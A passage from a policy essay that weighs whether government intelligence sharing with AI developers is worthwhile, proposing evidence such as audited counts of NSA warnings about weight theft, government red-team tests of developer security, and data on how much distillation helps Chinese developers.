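The case for sharing would become much stronger if the government could show how often it has warned a developer of a threat the developer didn't know about, in time to stop it. The NSA could keep a count and let an outside auditor check it. A few warnings about planned thefts of model weights could justify the arrangement, but if the count were still zero after two years, the money would be better spent on testing and standards.

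It would also help to know how well developers can already defend themselves. Free services would add little if government hackers attacked a developer for eight months and never reached its weights. But if the hackers got in within a week, enforced standards would be more urgent than sharing intelligence.

Evidence about distillation could also change the priorities. Toner found too little public information to show how much distillation helps Chinese developers. If it gives them most of a new model's ability within months, guarding the weights would protect much less of an American lead than supporters assume, and cooperation among the companies that sell access to models would matter more than anything the NSA does for their networks.
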